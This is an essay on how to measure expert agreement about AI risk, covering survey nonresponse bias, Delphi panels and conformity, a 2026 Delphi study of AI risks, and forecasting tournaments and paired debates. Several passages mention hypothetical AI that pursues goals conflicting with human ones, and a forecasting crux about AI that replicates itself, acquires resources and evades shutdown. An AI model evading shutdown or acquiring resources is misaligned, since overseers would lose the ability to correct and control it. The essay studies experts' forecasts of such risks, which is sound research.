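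Yet the audience was far more worried than the ESPAI researchers even before Soares spoke. The mean estimate among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match across both questionnaires was 50.5%, about three times the mean in ESPAI 2023. Their question differed slightly from ESPAI's. It asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and it had them choose from ranges instead of giving their own number.

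Another question allows a cleaner comparison. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the exact wording of a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Before the talk, 93% of respondents agreed. The same sentence had drawn agreement from 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. If the audience came from a population like those voters, people who agreed must have been almost six times as likely to attend and answer as people who did not. This figure is rough because opinion may have changed since the poll, but it is well above the threefold effect that Christiano found hard to believe for ESPAI.

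Going to an evening lecture takes more commitment than answering an email, and a book with that title attracts a particular crowd. A survey known to decide the future of superintelligence would probably have more self-selection than ESPAI but less than the lecture. The bias could also run the other way, if the researchers most eager to answer were those who wanted the ban lifted.

The event also shows why background information may fail to expose a biased sample. Before the talk, people who already knew the arguments about AI risk gave much the same estimates as those who did not, and academics gave much the same estimates as everyone else. Correcting for differences in jobs or knowledge between the audience and the general public would therefore hardly have changed the 50.5%, even though the audience was unusual in having wanted to come.

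### A smaller sample, pursued harder

The commenter lilly proposed drawing perhaps 4,000 researchers at random and offering each $100. Another commenter objected that this would cost $400,000, far more than the roughly $138,000 that AI Impacts had paid its respondents. But organisers pay only those who answer, and lilly replied that if the response rate doubled to 30%, the 1,200 payments would total $120,000.

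The principle is sound, because a random sample loses little by being small. Suppose the organisers of the example survey invited 1,000 of the 20,000 at random, telephoned those who ignored the emails, and got 800 answers, 720 of them (90%) in agreement. Whatever the other 200 think, agreement among the 1,000 is between 72% and 92%. Generalising to all 20,000 adds a sampling error of about three percentage points at the lower end. The original survey had three times as many answers, but agreement could still be anywhere between 10.8% and 98.8%.

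It's unclear whether anyone could get 80% of AI researchers to answer. Grace told lilly that she had offered $100 in the previous round and "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly asked whether that difference was statistically significant and got no answer in the thread. In its FAQ, AI Impacts still lists paying some people much more than $50 as a possible way to measure the bias. The response rate might change if the payment were large enough to matter to a well-paid engineer. Paying 800 people $1,000 each would cost $800,000, which is a lot for a survey but very little to spend on informing a decision about superintelligence. The draft question from earlier would require similar payments anyway, because it takes so much longer to answer.

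Giving people more time to respond might also help. In 2023 the main group received its invitations on 15 October and the survey closed on 24 October, so a researcher on a two-week holiday could have missed it.

### Going back to the people who refused

After a large survey, organisers can draw a random sample of the people who didn't respond and try harder to get answers from them. In the example survey, they might choose 300 of the 17,600 and offer them more money, a telephone call or a single question instead of a long form. If 200 answered and 146 of those (73%) agreed, the estimate for everyone would be 0.12 × 90% + 0.88 × 73%, or 75%. This would imply that people who agreed were about three times as likely to answer the original survey as people who didn't.

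This would be the most direct test of nonresponse bias in ESPAI, and AI Impacts has not reported one. It would still leave out the 100 people who refused twice, who might be the most hostile of all or just the busiest. "No time" is hard to interpret, because somebody who cared more about the subject might have found the time. Most people may also ignore the second request, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. A free but weaker check is to compare people who answered the first invitation with those who needed four reminders. If agreement falls with each reminder, it is probably lower still among those who never answered.

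### Weighting

Another commenter under Grace's post, Joshua Blake, wanted AI Impacts to correct its results by weighting the respondents to match the invitees. Suppose 30% of the 20,000 invitees work in industry, but only 20% of the respondents do. Also suppose 95% of the industry respondents and 88.75% of the academics agree that superintelligence can be developed safely. The unweighted result is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 88.75, or 90%. Weighting the respondents to match the invitees changes it to 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 88.75, or 90.6%.

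Blake expected the effect on ESPAI to be small too, because the groups that answered at different rates mostly held similar views. Weighting takes very little effort and organisers should do it, but it assumes that, within each group, those who answer think like those who don't. If worried academics stayed silent more often than unworried ones, giving academics their proper share would not correct the error. The Harvard audience is an example of this problem.

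### Invitations from a colleague

The philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues tried a different approach in *Development of a Novel Methodology for Ascertaining Scientific Opinion and Extent of Agreement* (2024). They wanted to measure agreement among the world's scientists quickly and repeatedly. Emails from strangers are easy to ignore, so they recruited a coordinator at each of 30 institutions in 12 countries to email the scientists there. The email linked to a survey designed to take ten seconds. Scientists used a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, to rate the statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19.

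In June 2023 the coordinators invited 20,085 scientists and received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 34%. That is more than twice ESPAI's rate in the same year, from a list of similar size. Vickers and colleagues changed both the sender and the length, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the higher rate.

Even if 34% of invitees answered the example survey and 90% of respondents agreed, agreement among all invitees could be anywhere from 31% to 97%. The method also works best for a short statement that scientists can judge at once. Ten seconds is enough for the example survey's original proposition, but far too little for the three-part question that would replace it. Many of the relevant experts work for AI companies, where the coordinator would be a fellow employee and the employer would have a large stake in the answer. Some staff might decline for fear that a manager could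 see their replies, so an outside body would have to collect the answers and keep them anonymous.

Choosing the right sender could still help if the organisers combined it with the other remedies. They could draw 1,000 names at random, have a colleague of each person send the first email, pay people for the hours it takes to answer, and then pursue a random sample of those who still hadn't responded. They should also state in advance the lowest response rate at which they would report any finding about consensus.

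## Running a Delphi panel and telling agreement from conformity

A one-off survey records what researchers think before they have heard one another's arguments. One of the 240 people who disagreed in the example survey may know of a flaw that the other 2,160 have never considered, and the others wouldn't learn of it even if the response rate were perfect. In a Delphi panel they might, because members see one another's reasons between rounds and can change their answers. But people also change their answers when they see that they are outnumbered, and the final percentage doesn't show whether they were persuaded or just conformed.

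### What happens in each round

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that the method's purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Delphi was therefore meant to produce consensus from the start, which is a reason for caution when a panel reports one.

In the classical version, the first round is open-ended: members say which issues matter, and the organisers turn their replies into a questionnaire. For a method of building superintelligence safely, this round might produce a list of ways the method could fail, including some the organisers had missed. In the second round, every member gives numerical answers, and the organisers send back the median and quartiles. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a series of four questionnaires in which the organisers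 invited anyone whose answer fell outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider it. The organisers passed the defences on without names.

Today's panels are usually simpler. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, note that most organisers write the questions themselves and stop after two or three rounds, and that many don't ask members for their reasons. They recommend five to 20 members with different kinds of knowledge, although published studies sometimes use hundreds.

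Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, presented the design as a remedy for the faults of committees, where one forceful member can sway the rest, much of the talk is irrelevant and people feel pressure to conform. Answers are anonymous, so a doctoral student can contradict a Turing Award winner, who can then back down without losing face. The organisers control the feedback, so members receive only answers and arguments. The group's answer is a statistic such as the median, so nobody has to endorse a joint conclusion and members can still disagree widely at the end.

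The classical procedure requires a written defence only from members whose numbers are far from the median, which works against these aims because a busy expert can avoid the work by moving towards the median. Rowe and Wright suggest asking everyone for reasons, mainly because people who give the same number may have different grounds for it. With this change, dissenting would also take no more work than agreeing.

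A panel can still be divided when its answers have settled enough for the organisers to stop. In a few of the early studies, opinions gathered around two separate values, as if the panel contained two schools of thought. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds in the hope of forcing a consensus if members have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts.

### The 2026 panel of AI experts

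*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the largest recent test of the Delphi method on AI risk, a study of 272 experts. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran the study in late 2025 and published it in June 2026. The team recruited members by emailing people from a database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, asking members to nominate colleagues, posting a public form for self-nomination, and approaching others through its own networks. Members needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

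The organisers invited 826 people through the first two channels, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. That would leave about 109 members (40% of the panel) who came through the public form or personal networks. The organisers acknowledge that people who put themselves forward for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. About four-fifths of the members whose region is known were from North America or Europe, and nine members worked at frontier AI companies.

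The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Members said which risks they knew about and, for most questions, rated only those. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

In the first round, in September 2025, members gave ratings and optional comments. In October and November, they saw histograms of the panel's ratings, the anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of them, and could change their answers. The summary on AI with conflicting goals described a split between members who thought disaster unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic" and members who found the risk implausible with current designs. Members could open all 12 comments below the summary.

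Some members used the feedback to argue with the majority. One was surprised that so few colleagues thought the arts and entertainment sector was at very high risk from toxic content. Another dismissed as hand-waving an argument several members made about bias. The organisers chose such excerpts partly for clarity, so the excerpts show that some members read the feedback and kept their own views, but not how many did.

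Of the 272 members, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* does not show the September ratings alongside the final ones, so readers cannot tell how much of the agreement existed before anyone saw the feedback. To save time, the organisers pre-filled each member's earlier answers. This makes yielding to the majority a little less likely, since changing an answer takes effort, but an unchanged answer may come from a member who never looked at the question again.

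### Agreement on who is exposed

The organisers set a demanding rule for consensus. On a five-point scale, at least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median, and a majority had to equal it. The required majority was over 60% according to the methods section but over 50% according to the supplement.

They applied the rule to ratings of how vulnerable seven groups, including AI developers, users and the wider public, are to each risk. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the rule, compared with only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The panel agreed, for example, that AI users are extremely vulnerable to concentration of power. Members also mostly agreed that developers of general-purpose AI carry a high share of responsibility for dealing with the risks.

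Part of the contrast between 81% and 14% comes from the rule. If the median is the top point of the scale, more than half of the members must have chosen that point, so the 50% condition is met automatically and the 60% condition is nearly met. A median in the middle of the scale guarantees neither. Suppose 100 members rate a group and 30 say "minally", 40 say "moderately" and 30 say "highly". Every answer is within one point of the median, but the item fails because only 40% chose the median itself. The agreement at the top is still real, since 90% of members must have said "highly" or "extremely". But the 14% exaggerates how much members disagreed on items with a median in the middle.

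The panel agreed much less about which risks matter most. Each of the 272 members could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns for the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8% of members, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got about 12.5%, so members chose the leading concern only about twice as often as chance would predict.

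None of this agreement concerns whether an AI system can be made safe. The organisers asked what could go wrong, who would suffer and who should act, but not which safety measures would work, an omission they list as a limitation. Panel members can agree almost unanimously that developers are responsible for a danger and still disagree completely about whether developers can control it.

### Eighteen risks and no consensus rule

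*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's public summary of the study, opens its findings with the 18 risks that got at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Each panel member divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, and the published figures are averages. The organisers did not apply their consensus rule to these estimates, though a reader could easily mistake the result for something the panel agreed on.

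| Risk | Members claiming expertise | Mean chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

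These averages don't show how far members disagreed. The organisers report that after three rounds of feedback, members still "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. The disagreement was greatest over risks with no historical record, such as AI with conflicting goals, which is the subject closest to superintelligence.

The format may also have pushed the averages up. People who divide a total among several boxes tend towards equal shares, and an equal split among five levels would give catastrophe 20%. This might help explain why even the least alarming of the 24 risks had a mean catastrophe estimate above 5% in the scenario with extra safety measures. One member who rated toxic content wrote that catastrophe from this cause alone was unlikely within five years and gave it only a small chance.

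The study's threshold for deaths and financial losses is too low for its results to be compared with estimates of extinction. Its top level of harm also includes outcomes such as global democratic collapse and a worldwide loss of privacy, so someone who expects a surveillance state and someone who expects the end of humanity would assign their points to the same level. The organisers mention that forecasting tournaments, which used a threshold of 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. They also warn against reading 18 risks at 10% each as a high chance that at least one will happen, because they did not ask for the combined probability and the catastrophes could share causes.

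### Three ways for a panel to converge

Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most of RAND's experiments, answers varied widely in the first round and the spread narrowed in every later round. If panels converge on most subjects, convergence on a particular subject is weak evidence by itself. It has at least three possible causes, and only one of them is a reason to trust the result more.

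Members may change their answers between rounds because they learn something. A researcher who thought a safety method would fail might read a colleague's explanation of a safeguard she had overlooked. She may also discover that she misunderstood the question, in which case the first round exaggerated the disagreement. Other members may move towards the median to conform with the majority, without having met a new argument. Dissenters may leave, because a panel takes weeks or months and someone who has twice explained an unpopular view without persuading anyone has less reason to come back than someone whose view is gaining support.

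Suppose the organisers of the example survey convene a panel of 40, and 24 members (60%) agree in the first round that a method is safe. Eight of the 16 dissenters then leave. Support is now 24 out of 32, or 75%, though nobody has changed their mind. In the last round, four of the remaining dissenters give in because they are tired of being in the minority. The organisers report that 28 of 32 members, or 87.5%, agree, which would meet an 80% threshold for consensus.

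A second panel of 40 could also start at 60% and keep all its members. If 11 of the 16 dissenters find the arguments convincing, 35 of 40 agree at the end, which is also 87.5%. A government that saw only the final figures could not distinguish this panel from the first, in which the evidence persuaded no one.

The level of consensus a panel reports also depends on how readily its members change their answers. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi*, used simulated panels to test nine common measures of agreement. They scored how much each measure depended on features of the survey, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full dependence). The experts' flexibility scored between 0.2 and 0.5 for seven of the nine measures, while the number of questions scored below 0.03. A stubborn panel is therefore less likely to reach an 80% agreement threshold than a flexible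 one, even if both have seen equally good evidence.

### Does conferring make experts more accurate?

Harold Sackman harshly criticised Delphi from inside RAND in his *Delphi Critique* (1975). He argued that Delphi studies fell far short of professional standards for questionnaires, that organisers picked their "experts" in ways nobody could repeat, and that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. He attributed the panels' convergence to "manipulated group suggestion" rather than real consensus. Fred Woudenberg's review *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) found no evidence that the method was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. He thought that panels agreed mainly because members felt pressure to conform to the summary statistics.

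Rowe and Wright (1996) defended the method by pointing out that much of the criticism concerned poorly run early studies, which is no argument against a well-run panel, and that later evaluations had faults of their own. Their review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) found that Delphi panels did better than statistical groups in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. In a statistical group, members never interact and the researcher averages their answers. Delphi panels did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one, with the remaining studies tied. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured procedures, such as one that lets members talk between two rounds of private estimates.

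A tally of twelve to two is respectable, but it ignores the studies' size and quality. Rowe and Wright caution that the typical laboratory version differs so much from the original that generalising about Delphi is difficult. Many experimenters used students as the panel and asked them almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher who introduced the review, complained in *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* that there were few validation studies and that many did not report the conditions under which the panel had worked.

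Sackman and Woudenberg make a stronger case about why panels improve. In two experiments from the 1980s that Rowe and Wright describe, control groups answered the same questions again without learning what anyone else had said, and did at least as well as the groups that got feedback. So some of the improvement credited to conferring may come from having a second chance to think. Rowe and Wright reply that the feedback in such experiments was usually just an average, which gives nobody a reason to change their answer. That is fair, but one of the two experiments did circulate some written arguments. Rowe and Wright suggest that its task was too hard for any feedback to help, which may be true but is an explanation made after the fact.

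Their own experiment from 1996 is the most useful for separating learning from conformity. One group answered again with no feedback, a second saw the averages, and a third saw other people's reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most in the third group. Its members changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve their accuracy.

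The benefit also depends on whether the panel knows the subject. In a 1971 experiment, computing company staff and naval personnel answered factual questions. Their accuracy rose from round to round on questions about their own field and fell on questions outside it. Rowe and Wright's explanation is that people with little knowledge have no basis for defending a first estimate, so they drift towards the average of everyone else's guesses.

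This is a serious problem for a panel on superintelligence. Its members would be experts on present AI systems, on regulation or on the failure of complex machines, but nobody has experience of superintelligence itself. They may therefore respond to feedback more like sailors answering questions about computers than sailors answering questions about ships. The organisers could not check which changes brought people closer to the truth, as was done in the final step of the 1996 experiment, but they can find out what caused the changes.

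### Separating reasons from numbers

Organisers of a Delphi study could adapt the design of that experiment. Suppose they recruit 120 experts and divide them at random into three panels of 40, each with about 60% agreement at the start. The first panel answers twice without feedback, the second sees only the percentage who agreed, and the third sees only the arguments. If agreement ends at 62%, 80% and 65%, seeing the percentage changed many more people's answers than seeing the arguments did, and the organisers should not present the 80% as the result of persuasion. If the second panel instead ended at 65% and the third at 80%, the organisers could attribute the third panel's increase to the arguments.

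Hiding the numbers takes some care, because a member who reads 30 comments in favour of a method and 10 against it can work out where the majority lies. The organisers would have to show equal numbers of arguments from each side, in random order, and remove remarks such as "like most people here, I think". But in the 2026 study, every member saw histograms and comments together. Rowe and Wright recommend this combination for accuracy, but it makes it impossible to tell which of the two changed anybody's mind.

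False feedback tests conformity more directly. Organisers could give two panels the same arguments but tell one that 80% of members agreed in the first round and the other that 40% did. If agreement afterwards is 70% in the first panel and 55% in the second, the false feedback accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant tried something similar around 1970 in a Delphi study of teacher education. They told members that a statement the panel had rated below average had scored well above average, and members rated it highly in later rounds.

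Nobody should do this to the panel whose verdict might end a ban, because the organisers would be lying to people whose honest opinion they need, and critics could rightly reject the result. The organisers could instead run the test on a separate panel and explain the deception afterwards. They could also get much of the same information honestly by showing each member ten real first-round answers and telling them that the answers were drawn at random. With 24 supporters and 16 dissenters, most members would see between four and eight supporters. If those who happened to see eight became much more likely to agree than those who saw four, the numbers must have influenced them.

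These members may have behaved reasonably even if the effect is large. An expert on regulation who sees that 30 machine-learning researchers accept a technical claim may have good reason to accept it too. But her answer then adds no evidence to theirs, so the panel has 30 independent judgments on the claim rather than 31.

### Final answers, leavers and stability

Some members may give in without being convinced. To detect this, a separate body could ask everyone for a final anonymous answer some weeks after the last round, without showing them a summary of the panel's views. Ordinary Delphi answers are anonymous only among the members, because the organisers usually need to know who said what to compare rounds. If the four people who gave in on the panel of 40 returned to their real opinion, agreement would fall from 87.5% to 24 out of 32, or 75%, which is below the threshold. The test would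 miss anyone who sincerely came to believe the majority view just because most members held it, so it cannot replace the experiments with feedback.

People who leave a panel are easier to study than people who never answered the first invitation, because the organisers already know what the leavers thought. In the worked example, all eight leavers were dissenters. If leaving had nothing to do with opinion, the chance that all eight would come from the 16 dissenters on the panel of 40 is about one in 6,000. Real panels will seldom be so clear, but organisers can always publish the first-round answers of those who stayed and those who left. They can also report a second total that includes the leavers' last answers, which here would be 28 of 40, or 70%.

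Rowe and Wright leave open how drop-out affects accuracy. The panel improves if the worst-informed members leave, but those who leave may only be the busiest or the least patient. Asking them why they left would help to settle this. In the 2026 study, 58 members did not finish. For each risk, the reported number of raters matches the number of people who claimed expertise in it among all 272 members, so the organisers may have kept the last ratings of people who left. If they did, departures cannot have created much of the reported agreement, although those who left had no chance to be persuaded in the rounds they missed.

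Organisers need to check stability member by member. If 24 of 40 members agree in two successive rounds, the total looks settled, but six supporters and six dissenters may have switched sides. Nearly a third of the panel would still be undecided, and another round or another month might produce a different majority. The organisers could require, for instance, that at least 80% of members agree and no more than 5% have changed sides since the previous round. There is little evidence on how many rounds to run. In one experiment, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another, the quality of the estimates rose until the fourth.

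Even in a panel that passed all these tests, members could read an objection, leave it unanswered and enter the same number as before. In an ordinary argument, an opponent would press them for a reply. The 2026 study suggests that adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, might resolve disputes that its three rounds only revealed.

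## What forecasting tournaments and paired debates did to disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people who disagree about AI risk to argue about it for weeks or months, explain their estimates and revise them. Neither attempt brought the two sides close to agreement.

### Rewards for persuading others

Forecasters usually improve by finding out that they were wrong, which takes too long when the question is about human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are therefore poorly suited to the subject, especially since few short-term events are good proxies for the long-term outcome. The institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and also rewarded participants for their explanations.

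About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, including AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists who study threats to humanity. According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, participants would answer questions about AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war over periods from under three years to more than thirty, and teams would write explanations to persuade other people to change their views. Hadshar describes four stages, with incentives for both accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. Participants forecast alone, then with people from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning.

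Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the median superforecaster's. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters, so the relative gap was only a little narrower.

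The two groups often disagreed much less about the near future than about whether AI will end humanity. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2035.

Karger and colleagues find the stalemate puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends, because each side should have treated the other's considered estimate as evidence. They find it less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. Consistent with this, participants who argued most strongly that AI is dangerous gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The same habit could keep a sceptic's estimate at one in a thousand, because nothing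 that happens next year will show that estimate to be wrong either.

Some readers and participants blamed the tournament itself. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments for AI risk and had too little time to absorb them while answering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, wrote that comments and messages within teams declined over the months. The institute designed its next project partly to test these complaints.

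### Eight weeks in pairs

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "sceptics" from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the chance above 10%. They began their search for this second group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and paid for the project.

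The participants argued about one question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted only if humanity went extinct, or if its economy or population collapsed to a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. A permanent loss of control that left billions of people alive would not count, though it would in ESPAI.

The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when online discussions turned combative. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

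| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. Almost all of the change came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group.

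The debate shouldn't be credited with the whole fifth. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates gave this growing attention as their reason. One of them had gone from 60% to 30%, partly because a coordinated slowdown now seemed more likely. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like a debate argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so they couldn't measure how far the participants would have moved without the debate.

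### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift somebody's estimate of the risk. Most of the ones they developed would have an answer by 2030. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will have shown it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. She therefore expects to move by 5.6 points on average (0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3), which makes this a fairly strong crux by the project's standards. An event that would greatly raise her estimate but that she considers almost impossible would be a weak crux.

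Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. The table gives the median answers to five of these questions. Before participants considered any crux, the median forecast was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: sceptics | Chance of the event: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
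|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate has halved | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree that a theoretical solution to alignment should work | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
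| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |

The question that most narrowed the disagreement between the two sides was about METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

Even so, the expected effect was small. In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical, the sceptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the sceptic would move to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, the gap would shrink to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, which gives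 an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On their preferred logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%.

Much of this convergence would come from good news, because the concerned side will worry somewhat less if evaluators have found nothing by the end of 2030. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if evaluators did find something, but considers that so unlikely that it adds little to the expected change. In any case, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because her current estimate would then have to be above 0.1%.

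Some news would widen the disagreement between the groups. The question about alignment researchers was among the most informative for the concerned side, but the median sceptic said the answer would make no difference. One sceptic wrote that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views was no reason to change his own. The most likely result was that the researchers would stay worried, the concerned participants would take this as bad news and raise their estimates, and the sceptics would not change theirs. For the median pair, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the gap to widen by about 10%.

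Several questions that people often argue about in public had no value for the median person in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment.

### Two stories about the same world

These results may mean that the dispute rests on background views that events before 2030 will do little to test. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that extinction would require a long series of failures. Concerned participants reasoned from what happened to animals that met a more intelligent species, and thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

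Each group's way of reasoning can produce its estimate from ordinary-looking probabilities. Suppose a sceptic thinks that five things must go wrong before humanity dies out, and gives each a 25% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Her estimate is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Her opponent thinks that three things must go right for humanity to survive, and gives each a 90% chance. The chance of survival is then 0.9³, or 73%, and the risk of extinction is 27%. The two could agree about the next AI model, law and accident and still disagree about which list to use.

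Other answers support this reading. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that would still need people, and they thought there was a fair chance that society would decide against using the technology widely.

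The groups gave similar estimates of the chance of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, at 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 were much further apart, at 0.02% and 12%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that part of the dispute is about timing. That is plausible, but the two questions also cover different outcomes, since the thousand-year one includes a halving of the population and very low human well-being as well as extinction. Similar thousand-year estimates are also little help to a government deciding about a system that a company wants to build in 2035.

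*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts such disputes by whether they concern definitional, factual, causal or moral premises. The institute had fixed the definition, and participants' moral views were closer than their estimates suggest. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Most of the remaining disagreement was about causes, such as whether an advanced AI would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill people.

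### Extreme participants and a short format

The disagreement may instead have persisted because the institute chose people who were bound to disagree and gave them too little time. It picked sceptics with estimates below 1% and looked for concerned participants above 10%, which left out much of the field, including anyone at the ESPAI 2023 median of 5%. A researcher who has never publicly defended a position on AI risk might change their estimate much more in eight weeks than a superforecaster who has already defended 0.1% throughout a tournament. Because the 22 participants were selected for disagreement, their results can show that informed disagreement is possible, but not how common it is.

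Lack of time is a weaker objection here than it was for the tournament, because participants spent at least 25 hours on a single subject. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists matched what the other side had written about its own position fairly well. Sceptics knew the arguments that alignment might be technically hard and that competition makes companies careless, and the concerned group knew the argument that killing every human would be difficult. Ignorance of the opposing case is therefore a poor explanation for the disagreement.

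Being able to list an argument is different from understanding why it persuades people, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that deeper understanding may take longer. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them. A stricter test would ask judges to read anonymous summaries of a position and guess which were written by people who hold it. If the judges did no better than chance, misunderstanding would be unlikely to explain the disagreement.

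The 5% figure is also somewhat suspect because it records how far people *said* they would move. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet within weeks three had lowered them because politicians were taking the risk seriously. Some answers changed with more thought. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters with a growing death toll would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour on a version of the same question, the answer was 17%, which is below the starting estimate. The 5% covers only one crux at a time, and nobody was asked what they would think if several surprising things happened together.

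The evidence fits the first reading better for these 22 people. They had heard the other side's case and could repeat it, but still trusted different kinds of argument. Nobody has run the same exercise with a random sample of AI researchers, so we don't know how far the result extends to them in general.

### Did events do what debate could not?

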